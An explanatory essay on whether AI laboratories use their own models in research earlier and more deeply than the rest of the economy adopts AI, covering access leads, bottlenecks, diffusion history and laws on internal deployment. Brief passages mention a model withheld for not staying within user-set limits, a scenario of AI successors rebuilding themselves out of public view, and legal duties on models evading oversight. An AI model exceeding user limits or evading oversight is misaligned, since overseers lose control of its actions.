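# Why AI research may adopt AI faster than the rest of the economy

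## The argument and the terms it needs

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people in the field call them laboratories. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and computer code to write, answer questions and program. Many of these models now also work as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps after a person assigns it. For example, an agent may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

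AI laboratories sell their models to other organisations and also use them in their own work, including AI research, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI models more capable or cheaper. This research includes writing code, running experiments, and carrying out the training runs in which a model learns from data. AI can therefore help to produce better AI. It can also help lawyers, shops and factories, and if it helps enough of them, the effect should appear in economic statistics such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. A common argument is that AI may speed up AI research before its effect on the wider economy appears in these statistics.

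The argument is that the companies that build AI are well placed to be its first heavy users. They have each new model before their customers do, and they employ people who know how to use it well. Few outside rules limit researchers' use of unreleased models, and the company benefits if research speeds up. Much of the research is also done on computers, where current AI works best. A hospital or a building firm has few of these advantages. AI should therefore change the pace of AI progress while its effect on the wider economy is still small.

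Set out as premises, the argument has five parts and a conclusion:

1. Laboratories have the newest models first. The time between a laboratory's first working use of a model and its customers' first use of it is the access lead.
2. Laboratory staff can put a new model to work quickly, because they already know how such models behave and where they fail.
3. Few outside rules delay a laboratory's use of its own models.
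4. The laboratory itself gains from faster research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), a piece of journalism on automated AI research, describes the prize for automating first as a decisive advantage over competitors.
5. Much of AI research is work that AI can do.

Conclusion: AI affects AI progress before it visibly affects the economy.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs two more assumptions that people making the argument often leave unstated. The first is that faster work on single tasks adds up to faster research overall. The second is that the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. If accountants and call centres adopted each new model within months, laboratories would still be earlier, but economic statistics would show AI's effects soon after.

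### Who has made the argument

Several writers have each contributed part of the argument, and the oldest part is about why the wider economy may change slowly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, debated online how suddenly AI would transform the world. Paul Christiano expected large and growing economic effects for years before the transformation. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected GDP to stay roughly on trend until very late, because better technology changes little in most sectors, where laws and slow institutions set the pace. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, he said, and then wait years for permission to sell it. Flawless machine translation would still leave many barriers to trade and hiring across borders, since language is only one of them. He named coding tools, "a relatively unregulated industry", as a place where AI income might jump.

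Yudkowsky gave further reasons in two other conversations that year. In the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that a driverless car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless on existing roads. A new city that admitted only such cars could benefit from them, but nobody builds such cities. GDP also combines the output of many production chains, each with several bottlenecks, so a large improvement in one component barely changes the total. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he partly blamed business owners, who would add one AI function to a mostly human industry, take the profit and attempt nothing bigger.

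Yudkowsky did not quite claim that laboratories adopt AI first. He came closest in a reply to Christiano, who had imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep most of the results out of GDP, though he granted that the spending itself might add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. He also described, as one possibility among many, a DeepMind system that helps with a dozen internal experiments and whose successors then rebuild themselves out of public view. He used the example to show that a technical forerunner need not have a proportionate effect on the world.

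Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that AI research will adopt AI quickly, in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He answered sceptics who point to robotics or to laboratory work in biology by writing, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes an experiment to test it, interprets the result and starts again, and can do all of this on a computer. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to speed up first, robotics and the other sciences to follow within years, and industry to come after them. However, his argument is about full automation. With anything less, even very good AI assistants, he expected human researchers to remain a major bottleneck and the overall gain to be relatively small. The essay therefore gives little support to claims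 about laboratories that have automated half the job.

In early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that American laboratories "have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering operations". He asked readers to accept that AI research consists largely of optimising software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces; that much of this work is software engineering; that AI models are reaching high levels of human competence; and that laboratory leaders and staff are serious about automating research and truthful when they say that AI writes much of their code. Readers have to take the last point on trust, since Ball says the change is happening "almost entirely behind closed doors". Yudkowsky gives reasons why the economy would adopt AI late, and Aschenbrenner and Ball give reasons why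 AI research could adopt it early, but none of them compares the two delays.

### The terms

Suppose that a company sells an AI bookkeeping tool to the hundred shops on a high street.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone competent uses it. The tool can turn a box of receipts into correct monthly accounts if a bookkeeper sets it up properly. It has this capability even if no shop ever buys it.

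*Adoption* means actual use in work, and it has two measures. *Breadth* is the share of potential users who use the tool at all, and *depth* is the share of the work it does. If 60 of the 100 shops on a street use an AI tool for bookkeeping, breadth is 60%. If each shop has ten hours of bookkeeping a month and each of the 60 gives the tool one hour, the tool does 60 of the 1,000 hours, so depth is 6%. A survey of which shops use the tool would therefore show much higher adoption than their time sheets would.

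*Economic impact* is the change in output, prices, wages or employment that results from use. Adoption can happen without it. For example, the shopkeepers sell a little more if they spend the sixty free hours serving customers, but not if they spend them checking the tool's sums.

*Internal use* is a laboratory's use of its own models for its own work, whether or not the public can use them. Similarly, a company that makes accounting software might do its own accounts with the version it plans to release next year.

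*Uplift* is how much faster or more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. A bookkeeper who takes ten hours to do the accounts without AI and five hours with it has an uplift of two. But if the last supplier's invoice always arrives on the 18th, the accounts will be ready hardly any sooner. Waiting for the invoice is a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the speed of the whole process when the other steps get faster.

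A figure for uplift therefore means little unless we know what work it covers. If a share *s* of a job becomes *k* times as fast, and the steps follow one another, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. Situational Awareness gives an example in which AI automates 70% of a process. Even if that 70% then took no time, the remaining 30% would limit the overall speed-up to about 3.3 times. Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty with this point in their debate. Christiano's milestone was an AI system that makes humans and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether the journal editors who approve papers also had to become twice as fast. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the entire field, including whatever bottlenecks occur in practice, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers held it back permanently. This is the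 most demanding measure of uplift in use, and a laboratory can report large gains for its programmers while falling far short of it.

When an AI model speeds up its maker's research, the next model arrives sooner and can help develop its own successor. This effect is called *research feedback*. Bookkeeping lacks it, because using a model to keep accounts does not help build a better one.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

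The argument combines three claims: that laboratories adopt AI earlier than other organisations, that they adopt it more deeply, and that the consequences arrive earlier. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three.

An organization can adopt AI early but use it for little. For example, a laboratory may have a model three months before its customers do, but its researchers may use it for little more than polishing emails. A year later, a law firm may be using the same model for half of its document review. Yudkowsky went further and said he would not be very surprised by a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate much of AI research, either because earlier versions had been no good for it or because large companies had not adopted it.

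Deep adoption can have small consequences. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff that adds a large workforce of automated researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that human staff find efficiency gains of something like 400% a year. With the automated researchers, that rate might only double, or it might rise by a fifth, to 480%, if the humans had already been finding most of what was practical. Ball thinks it unlikely that gains would grow in proportion to the number of researchers, in which case ten times as many would bring 4,000% a year. The laboratory has adopted AI just as deeply in each case. By contrast, a call centre that gives AI only a fifth of its calls might cut its costs within the quarter.

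The claim about consequences can also be true when laboratories adopt AI only modestly, because it compares how long AI takes to speed up AI research with how long it takes to affect the wider economy. If a new technology takes ten years to show up in GDP, even a slight speed-up in AI research could come first. Evidence that the economy responds slowly to new technology therefore supports this claim, but it doesn't show how much laboratories use AI.

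The word "visibly" also poses a difficulty, because AI progress could speed up a good deal before anyone outside the laboratories could tell. Ball compares the public to a bystander who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and may not notice much difference. A test of the argument has to date the effect itself, which may come well before the public notices it.

### What counts as AI research adopting AI

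Four cases show where the boundary lies. In the clearest case, a researcher at a laboratory has a group of agents run variations of a training experiment overnight and compares the results in the morning. This is internal use of AI for AI research, and all five premises apply to it.

An AI company's sales team might also use a chatbot to draft messages to customers. This internal use raises the share of employees who use AI, but it improves models only through revenue, which is a different route to AI progress from using AI in research. A company-wide adoption figure counts sales staff and researchers together, so it is weak evidence about adoption in research.

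A start-up that writes a restaurant-booking app with a coding agent belongs to the rest of the economy, because its app does nothing to improve AI models. Its programmers may still rely on AI as heavily as anyone at a laboratory, and for much the same tasks, which makes the start-up a more informative comparison than a hospital. If start-ups like this one adopt AI as early and as deeply as laboratories do, the advantage comes from being a software business, and the laboratories' own head start is smaller than the argument implies.

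A chip firm that uses AI to design AI chips is hard to classify. Its use of AI does contribute to AI progress, because better chips make AI cheaper to train and run. Yudkowsky put nearly the same example to Christiano, in which a narrow AI program helps lay out a TPU, Google's own AI chip, and researchers with the new chips then write in one month a paper that would have taken two. Christiano answered that this would meet his milestone only if the entire field moved twice as fast. The chip firm, however, gets a laboratory's models no earlier than other customers do, and its designs must be manufactured before any researcher benefits. It is more accurate to treat the firm as a neighbouring industry that speeds up AI progress from outside AI research. Counting it with the researcher and the overnight agents would credit the laboratories' early adoption with this slower, indirect effect.

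## Earlier access and staff who can use it

How much a laboratory gains from early access to a new model depends on how long it has the model before others do. Laboratories rarely announce when their researchers first got useful work out of a model, so outsiders have to estimate the date from other dates, such as the end of training or the first published result.

### How long the access leads have been

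GPT-4 is the best-known older case. It finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, the document on testing and safety that a laboratory publishes with a new model. OpenAI began selling it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, although Microsoft had been running it in the Bing chatbot since February. OpenAI spent much of that time testing and adjusting the model, so its staff did not have the finished version for all seven months.

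The dates are firmer for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and published the card 42 days later, on 7 April. It did not put the model on general sale. In June it published a system card for the next model of this class, which had two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ordinary customers therefore got nothing comparable until more than three months after Anthropic's staff did.

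The date when OpenAI's staff first had access to GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September 2026, is less certain. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science to which an internal version of Astra had contributed, according to the Czech site Computertrends (*OpenAI vydává GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The staff's lead was therefore at least 33 days, and probably longer, because the mathematics must have taken some time. On a page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote only that its staff had the model "weeks before launch".

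Customers never got the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held it back in late September because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users set, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

| Model | The laboratory had it by | Outsiders got it | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
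| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (first staff use) | 7 April 2026, restricted | 42 days; over 3 months for ordinary customers, who got a later model | *Claude Mythos Preview*; Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 (published results) | 3 September 2026, restricted at first | at least 33 days | Computertrends; Axios |
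| GPT-6.1 Astra | late September 2026 (decision to hold it back) | never; its successor came on 17 November | nearly 2 months, counted to the successor | Bloomberg |

Only the Mythos Preview entry starts from a known date of internal use. The GPT-4 figure is probably too long and the Astra figure too short, so the table does not show whether leads have shrunk since 2022. It does suggest leads of one to several months.

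### What a lead is worth

Models improve quickly enough that a lead of a few months can matter. One common measure of a model is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. If that length doubles every four months, a laboratory that is *L* months ahead of its customers has a model that can handle tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long. When customers have a model that can complete one-hour tasks, a laboratory with a three-month lead has one that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long, or about an hour and forty minutes. With a six-month lead, the tasks are about 2.8 times as long, or about two hours and fifty minutes.

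By this formula, the 42-day lead with Mythos Preview would give an advantage of only about 1.3 times, and a tenfold advantage would require a lead of more than thirteen months. The formula also treats progress as smooth, but models arrive in jumps, so a laboratory may gain little from one unreleased model and a great deal from the next.

If the lead stays constant, the laboratory remains 1.7 times ahead unless research feedback widens the gap. The newsletter writer Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". Five days after Astra first reached outside organisations, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof from a newer model that it called significantly more capable. OpenAI was therefore still ahead after customers got Astra. Liberty adds that the timing may rule out Astra having helped build the newer model.

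OpenAI's staff claim a larger benefit from having Astra early. On 5 September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in a post reproduced by Liberty that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months and would ship the results at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

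This is a company's claim about its own product, made two days after launch by the head of a team that sells the model's services. Sottiaux gave no measurements, and the planned work had not yet shipped. His six months also differ from the six-month lead in the example above, because he was describing how much earlier OpenAI expected to finish some projects, and it had had the model for much less than six months. He also didn't say that the projects were AI research. The examples on OpenAI's page for businesses are product engineering (a fix to a memory problem that had slowed down Codex in a test environment) and marketing (a promotional video that staff cut from three hours of footage). Both are internal uses, but neither shows that AI research went faster.

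### Does competition close the gap?

A laboratory earns nothing from a finished model that it keeps to itself while its rivals sell theirs, so competition should push models out to customers quickly. Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support for this. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) that, after the release of the original Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding tests and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By 17 November the index stood at 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57, about level with the original Astra, and cost $1.01 per task against the original's $6.24. Customers could therefore buy the original Astra's level of performance for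 about a sixth of the price 75 days after its launch. Both GPT-6.2 models reached paying users and developers on the day they launched, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

Customers can also choose among suppliers. If OpenAI is holding back a better model but Anthropic already sells one as good, a hospital can buy Anthropic's. For the economy as a whole, the relevant lead is therefore the gap between the best unreleased model at any laboratory and the best model on sale from any of them. This gap may be smaller than each laboratory's lead over its own customers.

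Some customers also get early access. OpenAI executives told Fortune (2025) that a group of customers, including Shopify, Zoom and the legal start-up Harvey, had GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" before its release in December 2025. Latent.Space (2026), a small team, said in *GPT-6 Astra* that it had used more than 20 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, on Astra by the model's launch day.

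Staged and withheld releases, however, extend the laboratories' earlier access. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and OpenAI began with a small group for Astra. One reason was a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI said it had to expand capacity before a wider release, according to *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, in which the Greek site Reporter.gr relayed the Financial Times. This kind of delay favours internal use, because a laboratory with too few chips for all its customers can still serve a few thousand employees. Security concerns and government review can delay a release further. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* described a planned American process that would require government approval before a model's public release.

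But withholding a model lengthens the lead only if staff can use it. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits users set, and a researcher who hands an agent a valuable training run has the same reason to worry as a customer. If OpenAI's researchers avoided the model for that reason, having it two months before release gave them little advantage.

The evidence so far indicates that AI laboratories get models first, usually by weeks or a few months, and that they give favoured customers access for part of that time. A lead this short could not by itself put AI research years ahead of the rest of the economy. That would require other industries to be slow to use the models they can already buy.

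### From purchase to use

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's own doctor what treatment the patient had and what should happen next. First, a manager writes a case for buying the tool, the finance department finds the money, and the purchasing department compares suppliers. Because the letters contain medical records, data protection staff must then find out where the supplier will store them, who can read them and whether the supplier may train models on them. The IT department then connects the tool to the patient record system and checks that it never confuses two patients with the same name. Finally, the hospital trains its doctors and nurses, who work in shifts and cannot all leave the wards at once.

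The last step is to redesign the work. Someone has to decide who checks each letter, who is responsible for a wrong dose, and what the doctors will do with the time they save. Without this step the tool may save no time, because checking a draft against the whole record can take a doctor as long as writing the letter.

These steps mostly happen one after another, so if each of the five takes three months, the hospital starts to benefit after fifteen months. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(15/4), or about 13, since the hospital chose its tool. A supplier may be able to put a newer model into the same product, but the hospital will want to repeat at least some of the checks. In this example, the hospital's own procedures delay it by much longer than any access lead in the table.

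A laboratory that gives its researchers a new coding agent has already done most of this work. It has no supplier to choose and no contract to negotiate, although it pays for the computing time. Its code and experimental results stay on systems it controls. The agent works with text files and typed commands, which researchers already use, so they can connect it by starting it in the folder that holds their code. They need little training, because they know from building such models which tasks the models do well. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this knowledge as one half of laboratory researchers' "dual advantage". The redesign is smaller too, because programmers already run automatic tests and read each other's changes before accepting them, and these habits also catch an agent's mistakes.

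Unlike the hospital, laboratories have added a safety check before staff may use a new model widely. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal deployment took 24 hours, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required its own tests of Astra and then a period of restricted use before staff in general could use it as a coding agent. These checks shorten the laboratories' lead in access, but a day or even a few weeks is short compared with the hospital's fifteen months.

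### Why new technologies usually spread slowly

Economists have seen delays like the hospital's with earlier technologies. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a factory of the 1890s, a steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to replace one that still made money. In 1899 electric motors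 supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades for them to supply half. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

On this account, organizations that build their ways of working from scratch benefit first. A hospital that adds AI drafts to its old letter-writing routine resembles the factory owner who installed electric motors but kept the old shafts and belts. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and OpenAI in 2015, and both have rebuilt their ways of working several times since, so they have fewer old routines to replace.

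Even after adoption has begun, productivity statistics may not show it for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To get much from a new general-purpose technology, firms have to invest in things that national accounts mostly leave out, such as new procedures and trained staff. Imagine a clinic whose 100 employees treat 1,000 patients a week. If five of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI, the clinic may treat only 950 patients a week with the same payroll. Its measured productivity then falls by 5%, although it is building something valuable. If the reorganised clinic later treats 1,100 patients a week, measured productivity overstates the improvement, because the statistics leave out the investment that produced it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. After correcting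 for unrecorded investments connected with computers and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

This supports the claim that *visible* economic effects come late, but it also means that the statistics may look flat while the economy is already changing. The same applies to AI laboratories, where researchers who spend a month building tools for their agents run fewer experiments that month.

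Adapting a general AI system to a particular job also costs money, and many jobs are too small to repay it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a study of this cost for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The researchers listed 414 tasks in the American economy that computer vision could take over, surveyed people who did them about how accurate a system would have to be, and compared the cost of such a system with the wages it would save. About 80% of the tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, were still worth automating after the cost of adaptation. For example, if a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, a perfect system would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. A large industrial bakery could spread the same cost over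 many more workers, but most vision tasks are worth automating only in very large firms. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Like an industrial bakery, a laboratory can spread the cost of a tool across many workers. If it employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 a year each, a tool that does 6% of their work saves $30 million a year. The laboratory can spread the cost further by selling the tool to other companies.

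The Brookings figures may not apply to language models, however. According to the study, computer vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects, but a vision system for inspecting flour needs its own training images, whereas a language model can often switch from one office job to another after a few paragraphs of instructions. The study also estimates that if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, instead of each firm building its own system, AI would be cheaper than people for as much as 88% of vision work, measured by wages. Companies that sell access to language models already work somewhat like this.

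Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, drew the broadest conclusion from this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed. Adoption depends on how fast people, firms and institutions change their habits, so better models do little to speed it up. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They also see limits on development. The makers of driverless cars, for instance, could collect experience on the road only as fast as they could do so safely.

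This last point applies only partly to laboratories. A driverless car that fails can kill someone, but a coding agent that fails in a test usually wastes only a few minutes of computing, so its developers can let it fail thousands of times a day. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore strongly supports the assumption that the economy adopts AI slowly, but gives weaker reasons to expect laboratories to do so.

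In an advertisement for business customers, OpenAI says that Astra removes much of the delay for everyone. It concedes that most AI systems require firms to prepare data, redesign their work and build connections to other software first, but says Astra fits into existing work "from day one" because it can operate the same applications that people use. If this were generally true, the wider economy could catch up quickly, and there would be one less reason to expect AI research to adopt AI faster. But OpenAI tells administrators on the same page that enterprise access is off by default, and in March 2026 Sottiaux acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that Codex still needed significant work on security, company-wide management tools and versions that run on a customer's own machines. Hospitals using the software would also still have to decide who is responsible for a wrong dose.

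### Claude Code and the idea of lead users

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, a scholar of innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name *lead users* to users who have a need months or years before most of the market does and would gain a lot from a solution. A lead user often has good reason to build that solution instead of waiting for a product. Von Hippel had earlier found that users of scientific instruments, mostly scientists who needed them for their own research, invented and first built about 80% of the important improvements, and manufacturers got involved later. A lead user can skip most of the hospital's steps, because the person who makes the tool already knows the work it has to fit.

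AI laboratories look like a strong case, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers a test. It started in September 2024, according to a summary of a talk by the software company ZenML. The engineer Boris Cherny developed it as a side project, and engineers across the company flocked to it for months, as Bloomberg reported in *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). According to Cherny's account, summarised on the site Stellar Moments, he gave the prototype to his team two days after he first had it working. The next morning he found a colleague writing code with it and told him it was not ready. When Anthropic reviewed the tool for public release, around November or December 2024, internal use was rising so steeply that Dario Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing people to use it. The public got a preview in February 2025, about five months after the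 project started.

Von Hippel's idea predicts both the spread inside Anthropic and what followed outside, where other programmers met the same need a little later. Cherny had expected to sell Claude Code to the managers of large companies, but it spread from one programmer to another, according to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*. Programmers tried it on evenings or weekends and took it to work if they liked it, and their teams followed.

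The tool's origin fits the lead-user pattern less well. A lead user starts from a need, but according to ZenML's summary, Cherny was experimenting to learn how Anthropic's programming interface worked. He seems to have found the need afterwards, when his colleagues kept using the prototype.

The story of Claude Code is also weak evidence for the premise about early access to models. Stellar Moments identifies the prototype's model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic had been selling a model of that name since June 2024. Outside programmers could have built much the same thing, and some already had. Aider, a free coding assistant that also runs from typed commands, dates from 2023. The story better supports the premise about able staff, because Anthropic had a large group of programmers who were curious about the model, free to try an unfinished tool, and close enough to its inventor to complain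 to him.

One habit of Cherny's team combines earlier access with the skill to use it. They design for the model they expect to have in six months instead of the current one, so that the tool is ready when the model arrives. Anyone can try this, but people who work where the next model is being trained can better guess what it will be able to do.

OpenAI's Codex is a weaker example. When it announced Codex, OpenAI wrote that its technical teams had started using the tool daily, most often for repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming and reorganising code. This makes OpenAI an early user, but it doesn't show that OpenAI built Codex because its own researchers needed it.

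### Laboratories as large companies

The comparison with a hospital overstates the laboratories' advantage, because they are also large companies with old code, many teams and colleagues who must approve each change. According to Liberty, Cherny has said that Anthropic runs hundreds and sometimes thousands of agents a day on maintenance that once needed dozens or hundreds of engineers. That is heavy adoption, but it also suggests that the company has a lot of code to maintain.

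Agents can also produce changes faster than people can check them. Suppose a team writes 80 changes a day and can review 100. With agents, it writes 200, an increase of 150%. If people still review every change, the team can accept only 100 a day, so its output rises by 25% and the remaining changes wait in a queue. Safety rules can stop work altogether. For example, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until the teams involved complied.

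A start-up with ten programmers has shorter queues and little old code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced on launch day that it was adding Astra to its product, in a statement that OpenAI published. Parallel, a start-up whose software does research on the web, had results with Astra within three weeks. In OpenAI's *Parallel cut research time and cost in half with GPT‑6 Astra*, it reported halving the time and cost of one kind of task. Both are selected success stories from OpenAI's marketing, so they show how fast a keen customer can move but not how fast customers move on average.

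Liberty suggests multiplying a model's quality by how well an organisation can use it, and adds that a slightly weaker model in the right hands may achieve more than a stronger one in a slow organisation. Take the three-month lead from the earlier example, which lets a laboratory's model handle tasks 1.7 times as long. If the laboratory uses its model for 40% of the suitable work and a start-up uses the public model for 70%, the laboratory scores 0.68 (1.7 × 0.4) and the start-up 0.70 (1 × 0.7), so they are about level. The numbers are invented and the multiplication is crude, but they show that a laboratory needs to be only a little slower at putting AI to use to lose the benefit of a three-month lead. A laboratory has a large advantage over a hospital, mostly because of its staff and the way they already work. A good software start-up has much the same staff and habits, so the laboratory's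 advantage over it is mainly earlier access.

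## How few outside rules apply to internal use

The hospital in the earlier example spent fifteen months on its own procedures. In medicine, finance, law and construction, outside rules can add further delays before AI changes the work. A licensed engineer has to approve the drawings for a bridge even if software produced them, and a lawyer answers to the court for every case a filing cites. The third premise of the argument is that a laboratory needs nobody's permission to give its researchers a new agent.

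### What approval involves

Diabetes can damage the retina, and a specialist can see the damage in photographs of the eye. IDx, an American company, developed a program that reads these photographs without a specialist. The company first had to show that the program worked. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the program on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the program in April 2018. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and use with one model of camera. Clinics also needed a way to charge for the test, and a billing code for it took effect only in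 January 2021, more than three years after the trial.

The FDA authorises a particular version of a medical software product. If a change could significantly affect safety or accuracy, the maker normally has to apply again, although since the end of 2022 it has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. An AI laboratory can replace its internal coding agent as soon as the next model passes the company's own checks. Laws on data protection, copyright and computer crime still apply, but none of them requires the laboratory to get approval first.

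The contrast is smaller for other kinds of work, because many uses of AI in regulated industries need no approval either. A tool that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to check would normally not need FDA authorisation, and a bank can use AI to write marketing emails without asking its regulator. Software start-ups can also give their programmers agents as freely as laboratories can, so the lack of outside rules gives laboratories an advantage over medical diagnosis but not over other software companies.

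### The law on models that stay inside the company

Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before a company puts it on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory might not be able to rely on this exclusion for a coding agent that its staff use every day, because a company can put an AI system into service by using it itself. But the Act's strictest checks apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, and writing research code is not on the list.

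The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models apply mainly to models on the European market. According to a recital in the preamble, which guides interpretation, they should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether research on the next commercial model is essential to a product. A company may also have to notify the European Commission before release that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation. The company does not need to wait for permission, however, so the Act does not delay a laboratory's use of its own models in research.

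American state law covers internal use more directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they deploy it. But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use.

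Other duties do apply to that model. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover how the company reviews these risks before using a model extensively internally, and how it handles the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

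SB 53 can delay internal use only indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer's framework requires a 24-hour review before staff receive a new model, the developer breaks the law by skipping it. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties and one that looks more like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model above the threshold, even partly in New York, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This applies even to a model the company never releases. However, the statement has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and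 contacts, and the Act does not require a safety test for filing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to file. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new state office that receives the statements can also make rules. The Act mentions further reporting and publication as possible subjects, but not approval of models.

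The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. Large developers must regularly send the state emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The act also requires a yearly independent outside audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls one of the law's most distinctive features. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find that a laboratory has broken its own rules, but the laboratory's researchers do not have to wait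 for the audit before using a model.

| Law | In force | What it requires for a model that is never released | Does it delay internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In stages since 2024 | Very little; possibly a notice to the European Commission | No |
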